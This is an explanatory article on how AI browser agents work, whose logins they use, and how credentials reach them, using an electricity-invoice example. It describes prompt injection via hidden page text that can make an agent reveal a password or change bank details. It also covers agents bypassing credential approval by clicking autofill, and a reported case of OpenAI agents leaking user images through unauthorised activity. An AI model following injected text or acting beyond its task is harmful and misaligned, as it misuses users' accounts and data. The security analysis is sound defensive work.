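# AI agents in the web browser: supervised sessions and signed-in background access

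## How an AI agent acts through a web browser

A browser agent is an AI model that carries out a user's task by reading web pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms in a browser. The user states the task in ordinary language, and the agent works through the same pages the user would otherwise open. Suppose a customer of an electricity company asks an agent to download last month's invoice from her account on the company's website. Only she is allowed to open the invoice page, so the website has to treat the agent's requests as hers. A website that does this for the invoice will normally do it for everything else in the account.

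### From page to click and back

The model controls the browser through a second program, which developers call the harness. In each round of the cycle described in *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), the harness sends the model the content of the current page and the original task. The model replies with an instruction, and the harness carries it out. The harness then reads the page again, since the action may have changed it. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* calls the repetition of this exchange without user input the "agent loop".

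For the invoice, the harness first opens the account page and converts it into a form the model can process. One option is text. Browsers already maintain a simplified description of every page for screen readers, called the accessibility tree, which lists headings, links, buttons and text boxes with their labels and leaves out the decoration. It is much shorter than the page's markup. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), Vardanyan, who founded a company that runs such an agent, gives the example of a form field for entering a weight, which takes up over 100 lines in the markup and a few lines in the accessibility tree.

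Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a companion guide, shows that the model then receives a short line for each element, with a reference number. On the electricity company's page, the link "Invoices" might be number 4, the button "Pay now" number 5 and the link "Change bank details" number 6. The model asks for a click on number 4. The harness finds the link in its record of numbered elements and clicks it, and the browser loads the list of invoices. The old numbers no longer apply, so the harness reads the new page and assigns new ones. The model then picks the download link beside last month's entry. Once the file has arrived, the model replies in plain text without asking for another action, which ends the loop.

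The other way to show a model the page is with a screenshot. In OpenAI's *Computer use* guide, the harness sends a screenshot, the model returns clicks and keystrokes, and the harness performs them and sends a new screenshot. Google documents the same cycle for its own models. Screenshots capture things that the accessibility tree misses, such as spreadsheets and drawings that a site draws as a single image, but they make small targets hard to click. In October 2025, Vardanyan tried a commercial agent on calendars whose day cells were 24 pixels wide, and it sometimes needed several minutes of repeated attempts to select one date. Newer models may well do better, but such a calendar can still hold up a whole task, for example when an electricity company makes customers use one to pick a billing period. Many agents therefore combine text and screenshots.

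A model may also return several actions in one reply, such as clicking a search box, typing and pressing Enter. Anthropic points out that such a batch can complete a multistep operation in a single turn. A developer who wants a person to approve consequential actions therefore has to put the check before each action rather than before each reply. The harness also can't easily tell which actions are consequential. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) observes that the same click command may follow a link or delete an account, because the page's scripts and the site's servers decide what a click does.

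### How the website recognises the customer

To let the agent into the account, the website must also identify whose requests it is answering. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, is mostly stateless, which means that each request reaches the server without information about the last one. *Cookies*, a draft technical standard (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026), explains that servers usually solve this by giving the browser a small piece of data to store, called a cookie, and using it to maintain a session across requests.

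Signing in has two parts. First, the customer presents a credential, such as a password, a passkey or a one-time code, and the site checks it. The site then starts a session, a signed-in state in which it treats each request as coming from the account holder. A cookie identifies the session, and the browser automatically attaches it to later requests to the site. *Session Management*, a guideline from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes cookies from credentials, stating that cookies "are not authenticators" but can serve as short-term secrets during a session.

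NIST asks for session secrets at least 64 bits long from an approved random generator, which makes them impractical to guess, but they can still be copied. Most session cookies are bearer secrets, meaning that anyone who presents the cookie gets the access it grants. Google's *Prevent cookie theft with session binding* explains that a thief who takes the cookie from a victim's computer can impersonate the victim and continue the session. Google notes in its material for Chrome developers that multi-factor authentication does not prevent this, because the site asks for the second factor at sign-in and the thief uses the cookie afterwards.

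If a customer lets a browser agent work in a browser that already holds a valid cookie for her electricity company, the agent doesn't need her password or phone.

Two safeguards limit how long a signed-in session lasts and where it can be used. NIST requires services to end a session after a fixed overall time, and also after a period of inactivity, and to ask the user to authenticate again to confirm that the person is still there. Under the guideline, any session activity resets the inactivity clock, so an agent's clicks will prevent an inactivity timeout while the customer is away unless the site can tell them from the customer's own. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* explains how Chrome can create a pair of cryptographic keys on the user's machine, with the private key protected by a security chip, so that a website can demand proof that the session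 is still on the same device. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that the feature was on by default for Workspace customers using Chrome on Windows. Where a site uses it, a cookie copied to another computer should be of little use, but an agent inside the customer's own browser should be unaffected because that browser has the key.

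### Origins, and what the agent carries between them

The customer's browser probably holds a dozen sessions at once, including those for her bank, email and electricity accounts. The same-origin policy keeps them apart. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a page. These are, roughly, whether the connection is encrypted, which named server it goes to, and which numbered channel it uses on that server. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples: two pages in the same directory of one site share an origin, but switching from http to https, dropping the "www" or naming a different port creates a new one. When a script on one page asks for data that belongs to another, the browser compares the two origins and refuses the request if they differ.

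The policy restricts scripts. It has never applied to a person who reads the total on her electricity bill and types it into a budgeting website. Wang and colleagues count such manual copying as authorised, because the person knows about the transfer and makes it herself. An agent is software, like a script, and works without her making each transfer, but it reads and types through the visible page as she would, so the browser has no script to block.

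The data moves through the agent's interaction history, the record of instructions, observations and replies that the model receives at every step. Suppose the agent has downloaded the invoice and the customer then asks it to post a question about tariffs on a consumer forum. Her name, address and meter readings may still be in the history when it starts typing. Wang and colleagues stress that this kind of leak can happen without an attacker. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of the current page, which contains a frame from another site, and the agent writes the content of both the page and the frame into a text box on the outer page.

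They propose to restore the old boundary by tracking where each piece of data came from and asking the user before it goes to a different origin. Zverev and colleagues think this is the wrong boundary to restore. Many legitimate tasks cross origins, including the one with the budgeting website, so the user would face frequent requests for approval. But if an agent pasted account details into a public comment on the same site, the user would not be asked, because the data would not cross origins. This second objection is harder to answer, because an origin identifies the server that a page comes from, and a shop's server delivers the shop's own text, strangers' reviews and the customer's saved card details together.

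### Whose instructions, and whose authority

The model receives the user's task and the page's text, including strangers' reviews, together as language. Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that an AI model follows as if it were its user's instruction. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) warns that such text may be hidden in invisible elements or metadata, where a person viewing the page would not notice it.

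Under OpenAI's developer guide, only direct instructions from the user count as permission. That is the right rule, but when the model is left to apply it, the rule works only if the model can distinguish the user's instructions from text on the page. Anthropic says its own model sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they conflict with the user's. According to Zverev and colleagues, the people who can write such content include anyone who runs a website the agent visits, can post a review or comment on a reputable site, or has an advertisement in a frame on the page. A forum thread on where to find old invoices is riskier than the electricity company's own account pages, which may be among the safest text the agent reads.

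The mistake has consequences outside the model because it can make the agent a confused deputy, a program that uses one party's authority on an object chosen by another without checking whether that authority should apply to it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the case that gave the problem its name. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users could run a compiler (a program that translates code into executable form) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The system had also given the compiler permission to write to a billing file. When a user without that permission named the billing file as the destination, the compiler overwrote it.

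*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) applies the analysis to browser agents. The agent acts with the authority of the customer's session, but the page determines what it acts on, such as which button to press, which request to approve or which address to enter. Websites have long defended themselves against a related attack, in which a hostile site makes the victim's browser send a request the victim never intended. The standard defence is to check that the request came from the site's own form. That check doesn't stop an agent, because the agent opens and submits the genuine form, so its request looks just like the customer's.

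Prompt injection and the confused-deputy problem describe different stages of the same failure. A prompt injection changes the actions the model attempts. The confused-deputy problem arises when the resulting request reaches the website with the customer's authority and the website doesn't check it against what she asked for.

### A narrower kind of access

Giving the agent less authority would reduce much of this trouble, and some services allow it. Under OAuth, a common standard for connecting one application to another, the user grants an application an access token instead of giving it her password. Hossen identifies each grant by its client (the application that receives access), its account, and its scope (what the application may do in that account). If the electricity company offered a scope for reading invoices, an agent whose token had only that scope could fetch last month's invoice.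 A properly built service would refuse the request if something the agent had read misled it into trying to change the bank details.

A browser session has no list of permitted actions. It normally lets the agent do everything the account holder can do on the site. An agent that only needs to download one file from an electricity account could also switch tariff, redirect a refund or close the account. Some sites ask for a password again before a sensitive change, which helps, but users cannot add this check themselves.

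NIST warns that an access token can stay valid long after the user's session has ended and the user has left, and it forbids services from treating a token alone as evidence that the user is present. A token's advantage comes from the limits written into it, so a service that defines a scope broadly reduces that advantage.

People still send agents through the browser because the narrower route exists only where a website's operator has built one that covers the task, and an electricity company may see no reason to build one for household customers. Even large services have left gaps in that route. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, in a post it has since marked as outdated, its connected apps could summarise an inbox or find a free slot in a calendar, but to take action on those sites the user still had to log in through the agent's browser. The browser works nearly everywhere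 because it gives an agent the pages and forms that websites built for people. OpenAI tells developers to treat that reach as a security boundary rather than a convenience. Anthropic advises keeping agents away from logged-in sessions where possible and otherwise using a dedicated account with few privileges, with a person confirming any change to the account. That advice is sound for a company, but a household customer may have only one login, with full rights.

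### Two separate questions

Where an AI agent runs and whether anyone watches it can vary independently. An agent may work unwatched in the customer's own browser, or on a remote server while she watches.

Browser agents differ in whose session they use and in whether anyone is watching. Shapira and colleagues sort agents by the browser state they inherit. An extension works inside the user's active browser and has her existing sessions. Other agents start a clean browser on her machine, or a remote one on the provider's computers (a cloud browser). These agents have a separate session with its own cookies and begin signed out, although some remote agents let her sign in and keep that state for later. Separately, Shapira and colleagues assume for their attacks that the user leaves the agent, whichever type it is, to work without continuous oversight.

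The electricity customer can therefore start the agent in her own browser, where it has her existing sessions, and go and cook dinner. She can also watch a cloud browser throughout the task and take over to type the password herself. If she then sets the same cloud browser to fetch the invoice every month, the job becomes a background task that runs while she is not watching, possibly in the same session she supervised the first time. The accounts that a misled agent can reach depend on whose session it uses, and nobody has a chance to stop it before it clicks unless she is watching.

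## Whose browser session the agent uses

A browser stores its cookies in a profile, the folder that also holds one user's history, settings and saved passwords. An agent working in a profile can open the accounts signed in there, so the electricity customer decides much of what it can access when she chooses where it will work, before she types the task. She can let it use her everyday profile, a separate browser on her own computer, or a browser on the agent company's computers.

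Anthropic also uses "session" to mean a conversation with its model. When it promises in *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* that sessions "live with your account rather than a single device", it means that a customer can start a conversation in her browser and continue it on her phone, while her website logins stay in Chrome.

### Her everyday profile

Anthropic's extension, Claude in Chrome, clicks and types in the user's own Chrome with the logins she already has. Gemini in Chrome, which Google builds into the browser, also works in the user's own session. So does the assistant in Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, if the user also browses with Comet herself. Someone who installs Comet only for the agent and signs in to one site has in effect set up a separate session. According to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, Comet's assistant can buy things and send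 emails through the user's logged-in accounts.

The cookies stay on the user's disk. The agent can reach accounts unrelated to the task, and Shapira and colleagues treat every signed-in account as exposed if a page misleads an extension of this kind. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that the extension gathers its tabs into a coloured group so the user can tell them from her own. The group is only a visual aid, because Chrome keeps one set of cookies for the whole profile. If the agent opens her webmail in a new tab of its group, the inbox appears just as it would for her.

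These sessions began before the agent started and continue after it finishes. The customer can end one by signing out, and the website can end it or let it expire. Uninstalling the extension ends the agent's access but leaves the customer signed in.

Closing the laptop stops the agent's work but doesn't end the sessions. Claude in Chrome keeps working when the user switches tabs, but only while Chrome is open. It can run tasks on a daily, weekly, monthly or annual schedule. A scheduled task waits if it comes due while the computer is asleep or Chrome is closed, according to the guide *How to Use Claude's Chrome Extension and Browser Agent*.

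The customer doesn't have to be at the computer, though. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that a task started on a phone can use the Chrome extension on a connected desktop. She could be on a train while an agent opens her electricity account in her own Chrome at home.

### A separate browser on the same computer

In August 2026 Anthropic added a second browser to its desktop app. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes it as "Claude's browser, not yours". OpenAI's desktop app has one too, and *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says it doesn't use the customer's Chrome profile. Both browsers store their own cookies, so if she signs in only to the electricity company in one of them, the agent can reach that account and none of her others. A second Chrome profile with the extension installed would give much the same result.

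The separation limits which accounts the agent can enter, but not what it can do in an account once she has signed in.

Anthropic also lets users skip the new sign-ins by importing cookies from their usual browser, site by site. At launch, the company left out banking, email and single sign-on sites (the ones that sign a user in to other sites) unless the user chose to include them. According to its current help page, every site now starts selected, and the sensitive ones are labeled and listed first so that the user can clear them. The old default was better, because a user who clicks straight through may now give the agent her bank login, even though the same page strongly advises against using the browser for financial accounts.

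Importing a cookie also means that her browser and the agent's normally share one session, because the copy identifies the same session as the original. If she signs out in Chrome and the site cancels the session on its server, the agent's copy should stop working too. If she had signed in separately in the agent's browser, she would have created a second session, which would normally stay active after she signed out of the first.

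Logins in Anthropic's browser last from one conversation to the next on the same computer. Users of OpenAI's browser can clear cookies and logged-in status in the app's settings. Programmers using Anthropic's Claude Code tool can also choose whether the browser keeps cookies after they quit the app.

The browser stops when the laptop closes. The agent can use the browser only while Anthropic's app is open and online, even though the conversation with the model runs on Anthropic's servers.

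### A browser on the provider's computer

According to the current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's cloud browser has its own cookies and signed-in sessions, and it doesn't use the open tabs, saved passwords or existing logins on the customer's device. The agent can access the accounts the customer has signed in to there. The cloud browser could start with only her electricity account and, after several months of errands, hold about as many logins as her own browser. Shapira and colleagues call a remote agent that preserves logins this way "semi-stateful".

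A login in the cloud browser carries over to later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. The website largely decides when the login expires. A bank may sign a user out after a few idle minutes, while a shop may keep them signed in for months.

She can delete the cookies for one site or all sites in ChatGPT's settings, after which the agent has to ask her to sign in again. A website can also cancel any session it has started, and many let customers see where they are signed in and remove a device, so Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* goes too far in saying that users cannot sign the agent out from the website. But signing out on her laptop may not end the cloud session.

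The arrangement's main attraction is that the agent keeps working after the user closes her computer or turns off her phone, though it pauses if it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. In practice, saved logins are tied to the ChatGPT account rather than the device used to create them. In the test reported in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer signed in to two sites from an iPhone and could then use both logins from a Mac.

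### Visible is not the same as user-owned

Combining the two questions of session and supervision gives four situations, and the electricity customer could find herself in any of them.

| | Watched | Unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| **User's own session** | She follows Claude in Chrome in the side panel as it finds last month's invoice. | A scheduled Claude in Chrome task fetches the invoice every month while she is out and Chrome is open at home. |
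| **Separate session** | She signs in through the built-in browser of the ChatGPT desktop app and follows the agent's clicks. | ChatGPT's cloud browser compares tariffs in her account after she has shut the laptop. |

The scheduled task runs with the user's everyday logins while nobody is watching. The desktop app's browser has none of those logins, and she can see the same page as the agent. She would misjudge the risk in both cases if she went by whether a browser window was open in front of her.

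Users may not watch an agent even when its browser is visible. Anthropic's browser opens in a panel beside the conversation, where the user can see every click, but the company recommends it for tasks she wants to hand over while she does something else. If she turns to her email, the task is no longer supervised, even though the browser is the same.

### OpenAI's changes of arrangement

OpenAI has tried all of these arrangements in little more than a year. ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July 2025, had a separate session on what OpenAI called "its own computer". OpenAI warned on its help page that signing the agent in to websites could expose emails, files and account settings, and that the agent could change those settings or share files on the user's behalf.

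In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a browser that people use themselves, with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes two modes. In logged-in mode, the agent worked in the user's current browsing session and could use the sites they were already signed in to. In logged-out mode, it did not use the user's existing cookies, and it did not enter any of their accounts without their specific approval.

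Logged-out mode applies only to the agent. The electricity customer could have stayed signed in to everything in Atlas while the agent visited the electricity company's website without using her login. OpenAI recommended the mode to reduce the chance that an attacker who got past its safeguards could read a user's data or act in the user's name. The agent could have compared published tariffs in this mode, but it would still have needed a login to fetch the invoice.

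OpenAI planned to announce on 9 July 2026 that it was discontinuing Atlas, which was due to stop working on 9 August. The notice, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, pointed users to the ChatGPT desktop app, which has a separate browser, and to a Chrome extension, which continues Atlas's logged-in arrangement in a browser the user already has. At the end of August, OpenAI extended support to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi for the extension.

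The notice gave confusing advice about logins. One passage promised options for exporting cookies "where available", while another stated that users could not import cookies or active sessions into another browser. The notice also warned users to treat exported cookie files as sensitive. Simply no longer opening Atlas would not by itself have signed a user out of websites, because they receive no signal that a browser has been discontinued. While Atlas still worked, she could have deleted the sign-in data through the advanced settings described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*, or signed out of each site.

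The cloud browser launched in July 2026 with much tighter limits than ChatGPT agent had a year earlier. According to the launch version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it could visit only public pages. It accepted no credentials and made no payments, and a task stopped if the site asked for either. The browser might save cookies, but they did not let it browse as a signed-in user. Tasks could already continue in the background, so OpenAI introduced unattended browsing before it let this browser into anyone's web accounts. The agent could still use private data by combining public pages with information from connected apps, such as a tracking number from the user's email.

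On 25 August 2026 OpenAI removed the ban on signing in, at first for Plus and Pro subscribers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), they could hand off a task on some signed-in websites and step away, and the session might remain signed in for future tasks. Users type their credentials into a separate form that hides them from the model. The electricity customer's unattended cloud browser could then access her account as well as the company's public price list.

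OpenAI went further on 29 September with Dots, agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that a Dot has its own browser and signs in to websites with saved passwords, without showing them to the model. An expired cookie therefore limits a Dot less, because the agent may be able to sign in again without the user. When a Dot has no assigned work, it does research through connected apps, but OpenAI restricts it to reading and doesn't let it control the browser.

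### Reach and duration

The everyday profile and the cloud browser expose the customer in different ways. The difference is easier to see in site-minutes, the number of signed-in sites an agent can reach multiplied by the number of minutes it can reach them.

A task in the user's everyday browser profile can reach more sites, while a task in a cloud browser can leave access open for far longer. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes in a profile signed in to five sites. It has 5 × 10 = 50 site-minutes of access. A cloud browser that stays signed in to one site for 30 days has 1 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 site-minutes, or 864 times as many. These figures, including the 30-day session, are invented for illustration.

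However, this comparison favours the everyday profile too much, because it includes idle time for the cloud session but only working time for the profile's five sessions. If the customer leaves the extension installed, keeps Chrome open for eight hours a day and allows scheduled tasks, the agent could have 5 × 8 × 60 × 30 = 72,000 site-minutes in the same month. If only working time counts, a single 10-minute task takes 10 site-minutes in the cloud and 50 in the profile. The ranking depends on whether the danger comes from what the agent does during a task or from someone being able to use the session at any hour.

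The risk that a page will misdirect the agent depends more on working time than on idle time, since an idle agent reads no pages. Idle time does add to the risk of theft, because a thief can use a cookie while the agent is doing nothing. The customer's own five cookies would have been on her laptop even if she had never installed an agent, so ten minutes of help in her own browser adds no new cookie to steal. The cloud session exists because she wanted an agent to work for her, and it adds a cookie for as long as it stays signed in.

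Site-minutes also give every site equal weight. An agent with one minute in the customer's main email account, which can be used to reset the passwords of many others, could do more damage than an agent with a month in an account that only shows her meter readings. Asking which accounts the agent can enter and when that access will end would help her more than aiming for a low total.

### Stolen cookies

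Most cookie theft starts with malware on the victim's machine. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, describe programs called infostealers, which copy cookies from the browser's files or memory and send them to a criminal's server. Some wait for the user to sign in to more accounts. The three Google engineers conclude that software alone cannot reliably prevent this on any operating system, because malware that has gained access to a machine can read the same files and memory as the browser.

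A separate browser on the same laptop offers little protection here, since both sets of cookies are on the infected machine. A cloud browser keeps the electricity company's cookie off the laptop, but the laptop still holds the customer's ChatGPT login, and that login controls the cloud browser.

Criminals already steal logins of this kind. In a case from August 2026, infostealer malware copied the cookies of people signed in to Claude, and attackers used up the victims' paid allowances with them. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* reports that Anthropic ended the affected sessions, deleted saved payment cards and refunded charges. The company told customers to remove the malware before signing in again, because otherwise it would steal the new cookie too.

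Stolen ChatGPT logins seem to be more common. Infobae's *Cómo evitar que los hackers roben tu cuenta de IA* (2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar analysed 90 days of stolen data and found exposed AI accounts at 482 companies. A ChatGPT or OpenAI session appeared at 358 of them, or 74 per cent, although the article puts the share at about 90 per cent. The figures count companies whose logins appeared in stolen data and don't measure how many accounts were later misused.

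The design would make it possible for a thief with a stolen ChatGPT login to enter websites through the victim's cloud browser, though neither article describes this. The thief could instruct the agent that has the electricity company's cookie without needing to obtain the cookie. Requests for confirmation would offer little protection if they appeared in the conversation the thief was controlling. Infobae mentions a closely similar risk with Zapier, a service that connects other applications, where a stolen session gives an intruder ongoing access to the victim's linked email and file storage.

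Changing the password may not end a thief's session. Clearing cookies may not either, because it deletes only the browser's copy, and a stolen copy can keep working if the website hasn't cancelled the session on its server. A customer who suspects theft should sign out everywhere through the website itself, and do the same for the AI account.

### The provider as holder of the session

OpenAI's assurances about signing in to the cloud browser mainly concern the username and password, which it says the model never sees and ChatGPT doesn't store. But Notebookcheck points out that the cookie that keeps the user signed in remains on a computer at OpenAI.

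The customer therefore has to trust OpenAI in a way that she doesn't have to trust the maker of her desktop browser, which normally leaves the electricity company's cookie on her own disk. She can't inspect the remote machine or know who else has had access to it. If she deletes the cookie through the settings, she relies on OpenAI to erase it. A large company may well guard a cookie better than she guards her laptop, but it also holds many customers' cookies in one place, which makes a break-in more valuable to an attacker.

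Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's own agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, and that the company was still working out the full extent of its agents' unauthorised activity. A customer deciding where to keep her logins should therefore consider failures inside the provider as well as thieves outside it. The leak involved images, though, so it is not evidence that anyone has taken cookies from the cloud browser.

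### Cookies that work on one device

The technical remedy for copied cookies is Device Bound Session Credentials, the Chrome feature that ties a session to a key held on one machine. Ackerman and colleagues explain that the website issues cookies that expire quickly, and Chrome must prove it holds the key to get new ones. A thief who copies a cookie can use it only briefly and can't renew it.

Google reports a "significant reduction" in theft for protected sessions but gives no figure. Its publications differ on which Chrome version brought the feature to Windows users. Rubery names Chrome 145, while Ackerman and colleagues, in a later post, name 146. A gradual release may explain the difference. Since May 2026, Google has also applied the protection to personal Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, with no setting for users to change.

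Support on Macs is less settled. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found that Google was introducing the feature gradually from Chrome 147 and had placed his Mac in a comparison group with the necessary key service switched off. His browser gave no warning, and a website that offered the protection received no reply and continued with an ordinary cookie.

Websites have to adopt the method too. Helme's own service, Report URI, was offering it to 10 per cent of users when he wrote. So the electricity customer may have a protected Google account and an unprotected electricity account in the same browser.

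Device binding is also awkward for agents that have separate browsers. If she imports a protected cookie into Anthropic's built-in browser, the copy should soon stop working there unless that browser can use the key, and she would have to sign in again. If she signs in through a cloud browser, any key would belong to the remote machine. Binding could then stop a thief from using the cookie elsewhere, but it would not stop someone who controls that machine from using the session there.

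## How the agent gets signed in

An agent working in the electricity customer's everyday profile often doesn't need to sign in. If the agent uses a separate browser or a cloud browser, she usually has to provide a credential. She can type her password into the chat, type it into the agent's browser herself, enter it in a form supplied by the agent's provider, or let a password manager fill it in. The first method exposes the password to the model, and the other three are meant to prevent that.

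### Typed into the chat

The customer could include her password in the task. The model has to repeat it to type it into the login page, so the password stays in the interaction history. If the agent then opens a page containing a prompt injection, the attacker can use the injected text to ask the model for the password.

Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, written for the password manager company 1Password, describes users who put credentials straight into an AI application so that it won't stop at login pages and wait for them. The credentials end up scattered across prompts and logs, where they can remain for a long time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, conversations stayed in the user's history until the user deleted them, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to remove them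 from its systems. A limited number of staff and outside service providers could read them, for example to investigate abuse. For its current cloud browser, OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation.

Some people give agents their bank logins anyway. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, citing an October 2026 Axios report, reports that large American banks have found agents operating in customers' accounts. An Axios reporter told CBS that in many cases the customers had given the agent a username or password, but she didn't say how many had typed it into a chat.

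A leaked password is usually worse than a leaked cookie. The cookie stops working when the website ends the session, but whoever has the password can try to start new sessions until the customer changes it. They can also try the password on other sites, where it will often work if she has reused it.

### Takeover

In a takeover, the user operates the agent's browser herself. When ChatGPT agent reached a login page, it paused and asked the user to take control of its remote browser, and she typed her password directly into the page. OpenAI said it captured no screenshots while she was in control. Afterwards the agent tried to continue where it had stopped, though it sometimes had to ask her again.

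The cloud browser that replaced it also lets the customer take over from a phone or a computer. The agent asks her to do so when it gets stuck, or she can request a link. But on its help page, OpenAI promises only that the model can't see what she enters in the separate sign-in form, and tells her to use that form for credentials. It is therefore better to use takeover only for steps the form can't handle.

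Switching off screenshots hides what the user types, but the model can see whatever is on the page when she returns control. So she should finish signing in first and check that the page no longer shows a code or the answer to a security question.

When a user signs in through a cloud agent's browser, her password passes through the provider's computer, because the browser runs there. If the agent reaches a login page while she is asleep, it has to wait until she wakes up.

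### The secure sign-in form

OpenAI's form lets the customer sign in without operating the whole remote browser. When ChatGPT reaches a sign-in page that the form supports, it pauses and shows her the website's address, a preview of the login and boxes for her username and password. She may also have to enter a security code. Her entries go directly to the remote browser without passing through the conversation, and she can inspect the live page before continuing.

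The form hides the password from the model more reliably than takeover does, because she types it into a separate box and hiding it doesn't depend on the screenshots stopping at the right moment. The provider has the same access to the password as in a takeover, since the password still passes through its remote browser.

### A password manager that fills the login

A password manager stores a person's logins in an encrypted vault. On 16 July 2026, 1Password introduced a version of its password manager for Anthropic's Claude. MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026) describes it as available on Macs to people who pay for both services. It works through the Claude in Chrome extension, so customers need it only for accounts they aren't already signed in to.

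The customer first pairs the Claude app with 1Password, once for each 1Password account. 1Password checks the digital signature that macOS keeps for the Claude app to verify that Anthropic published it, then asks the customer to confirm the connection. When Claude starts a new working session, 1Password issues cryptographic keys for that session alone, and every later request must include proof that it came from that session.

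She then asks for last month's invoice, and Claude finds the electricity company's login page. Claude sends 1Password a request that names the site and can include a short reason. 1Password treats the request as unverified. It uses the request only to search the vault for matching logins, and it displays the text without formatting so the text can't imitate 1Password's own controls.

Next, the 1Password app on her Mac shows her the login Claude has requested. She can approve it, choose another, add more logins or refuse. She confirms her choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*. A task she started from her phone would probably stop here until she got back to the Mac, since the prompt appears there.

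Once she approves, the app sends the encrypted login to the 1Password extension in Chrome. The extension fills it in only if the page's address matches a website saved with that login. Claude stops reading and tracking the page while 1Password fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. The password is gone by the time Claude resumes reading, because either the form was submitted and the password left the page with it, or the submission failed and 1Password emptied the boxes. Claude receives only a report of success or failure.

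Claude sees part of the login she approved: its title, the username or email address, and the websites saved with it.

Without a safeguard, an agent that can click anything on a page could get around the approval step by clicking the 1Password extension's suggestions to fill in a login. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) describes a lockdown called Agentic Mode, which prevents this by hiding the extension's controls while an agent is using the browser. It applies even to people who have never connected 1Password to Claude. But customers can't use the extension to sign in elsewhere until they close Claude's group of tabs, according to 1Password's setup guide.

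1Password promises that a human approves every release of a credential. One approval covers the whole working session and can include several logins. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Claude can then move between sites within a task without asking again. The extension keeps the approved logins in memory until the task ends or the browser closes, for at most nine hours.

The system handles passwords and the one-time codes that 1Password generates, but not passkeys, and buttons such as "Sign with Google" may fail. The lack of passkey support is a security gap because a passkey works only on the website it was created for, so attackers can't steal it with a fake login page.

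### The same method in a remote browser

1Password had tried the idea nine months earlier, in a system it launched in October 2025 with Browserbase, a company that runs cloud browsers for developers. 1Password's extension runs in the remote browser, and Wang describes an encrypted channel that connects it to the device on which the user approves the request. That device can be a phone, according to SiliconANGLE's *1Password tackles AI credential risks with new Secure Agentic Autofill integration* (2025). A log records when, where and how the agent used each login.

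On 22 October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced a broader product called 1Password for Agents. TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* explains that an agent identifies itself with its own digital key and the user approves the login on a trusted device. Meta's Muse and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot were to get it first, within days, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Dots later. TechRadar and Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026) describe this staged release, though Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* lists them all as already working. The product costs nothing extra for individuals and families with accounts on 1Password.com, but it excludes those on the company's European and Canadian domains.

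How often the user has to approve a login depends on the agent, according to Mynavi News. If 1Password requires approval every time, a background task like the electricity customer's monthly invoice job stops whenever her session has expired and she isn't available. If it rarely requires approval, the agent can start a new session without her, much as OpenAI's Dots can with their saved passwords.

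Engadget also reports 1Password's assurance that credentials can't spread beyond the user's own devices. Apart from the website that receives the password, this is plausible for Claude on a Mac, because the browser is on the same machine as the vault. It can't be literally true of an agent with a cloud browser, because that browser runs on somebody else's computer. Encryption protects the password on its way there, but the password has to be readable in the browser when it is filled in.

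### What each method hides

The table follows one password through each method and assumes that the companies' descriptions are accurate.

| Method | The model | The agent's provider | The website | An attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed into the chat | Sees it | Has it in the conversation record | Receives it | May get it from a misled model, the record or a fake page |
| Takeover of a remote browser | Gets no screenshots while the user types | Runs the browser that submits it | Receives it | May get it if a fake page fools the user |
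| Secure form | Doesn't see it | Runs the browser that submits it and says it doesn't store it | Receives it | May get it if the provider's check and the user both miss a fake page |
| 1Password, browser on the user's Mac | Doesn't see it | Doesn't receive it | Receives it | Gets nothing from a page with the wrong address, but may get it with malware on the Mac |
| 1Password, remote browser | Doesn't see it | Can't read it on the way, but runs the browser that submits it | Receives it | Has a harder time with fake pages, but may get it by breaking into the remote machine |

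Whichever method the customer uses, the website starts the same kind of session once it has accepted the password. She may have approved a login "to download last month's invoice", but that reason appears only in the prompt and doesn't restrict the session, so the agent can also open the page for changing her bank details. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts, and says its guarantees end when the session begins and the agent's own safeguards govern everything after that. Engadget gives everyday examples of what can go wrong, such as an agent ordering the wrong product or booking a holiday that the user can't cancel.

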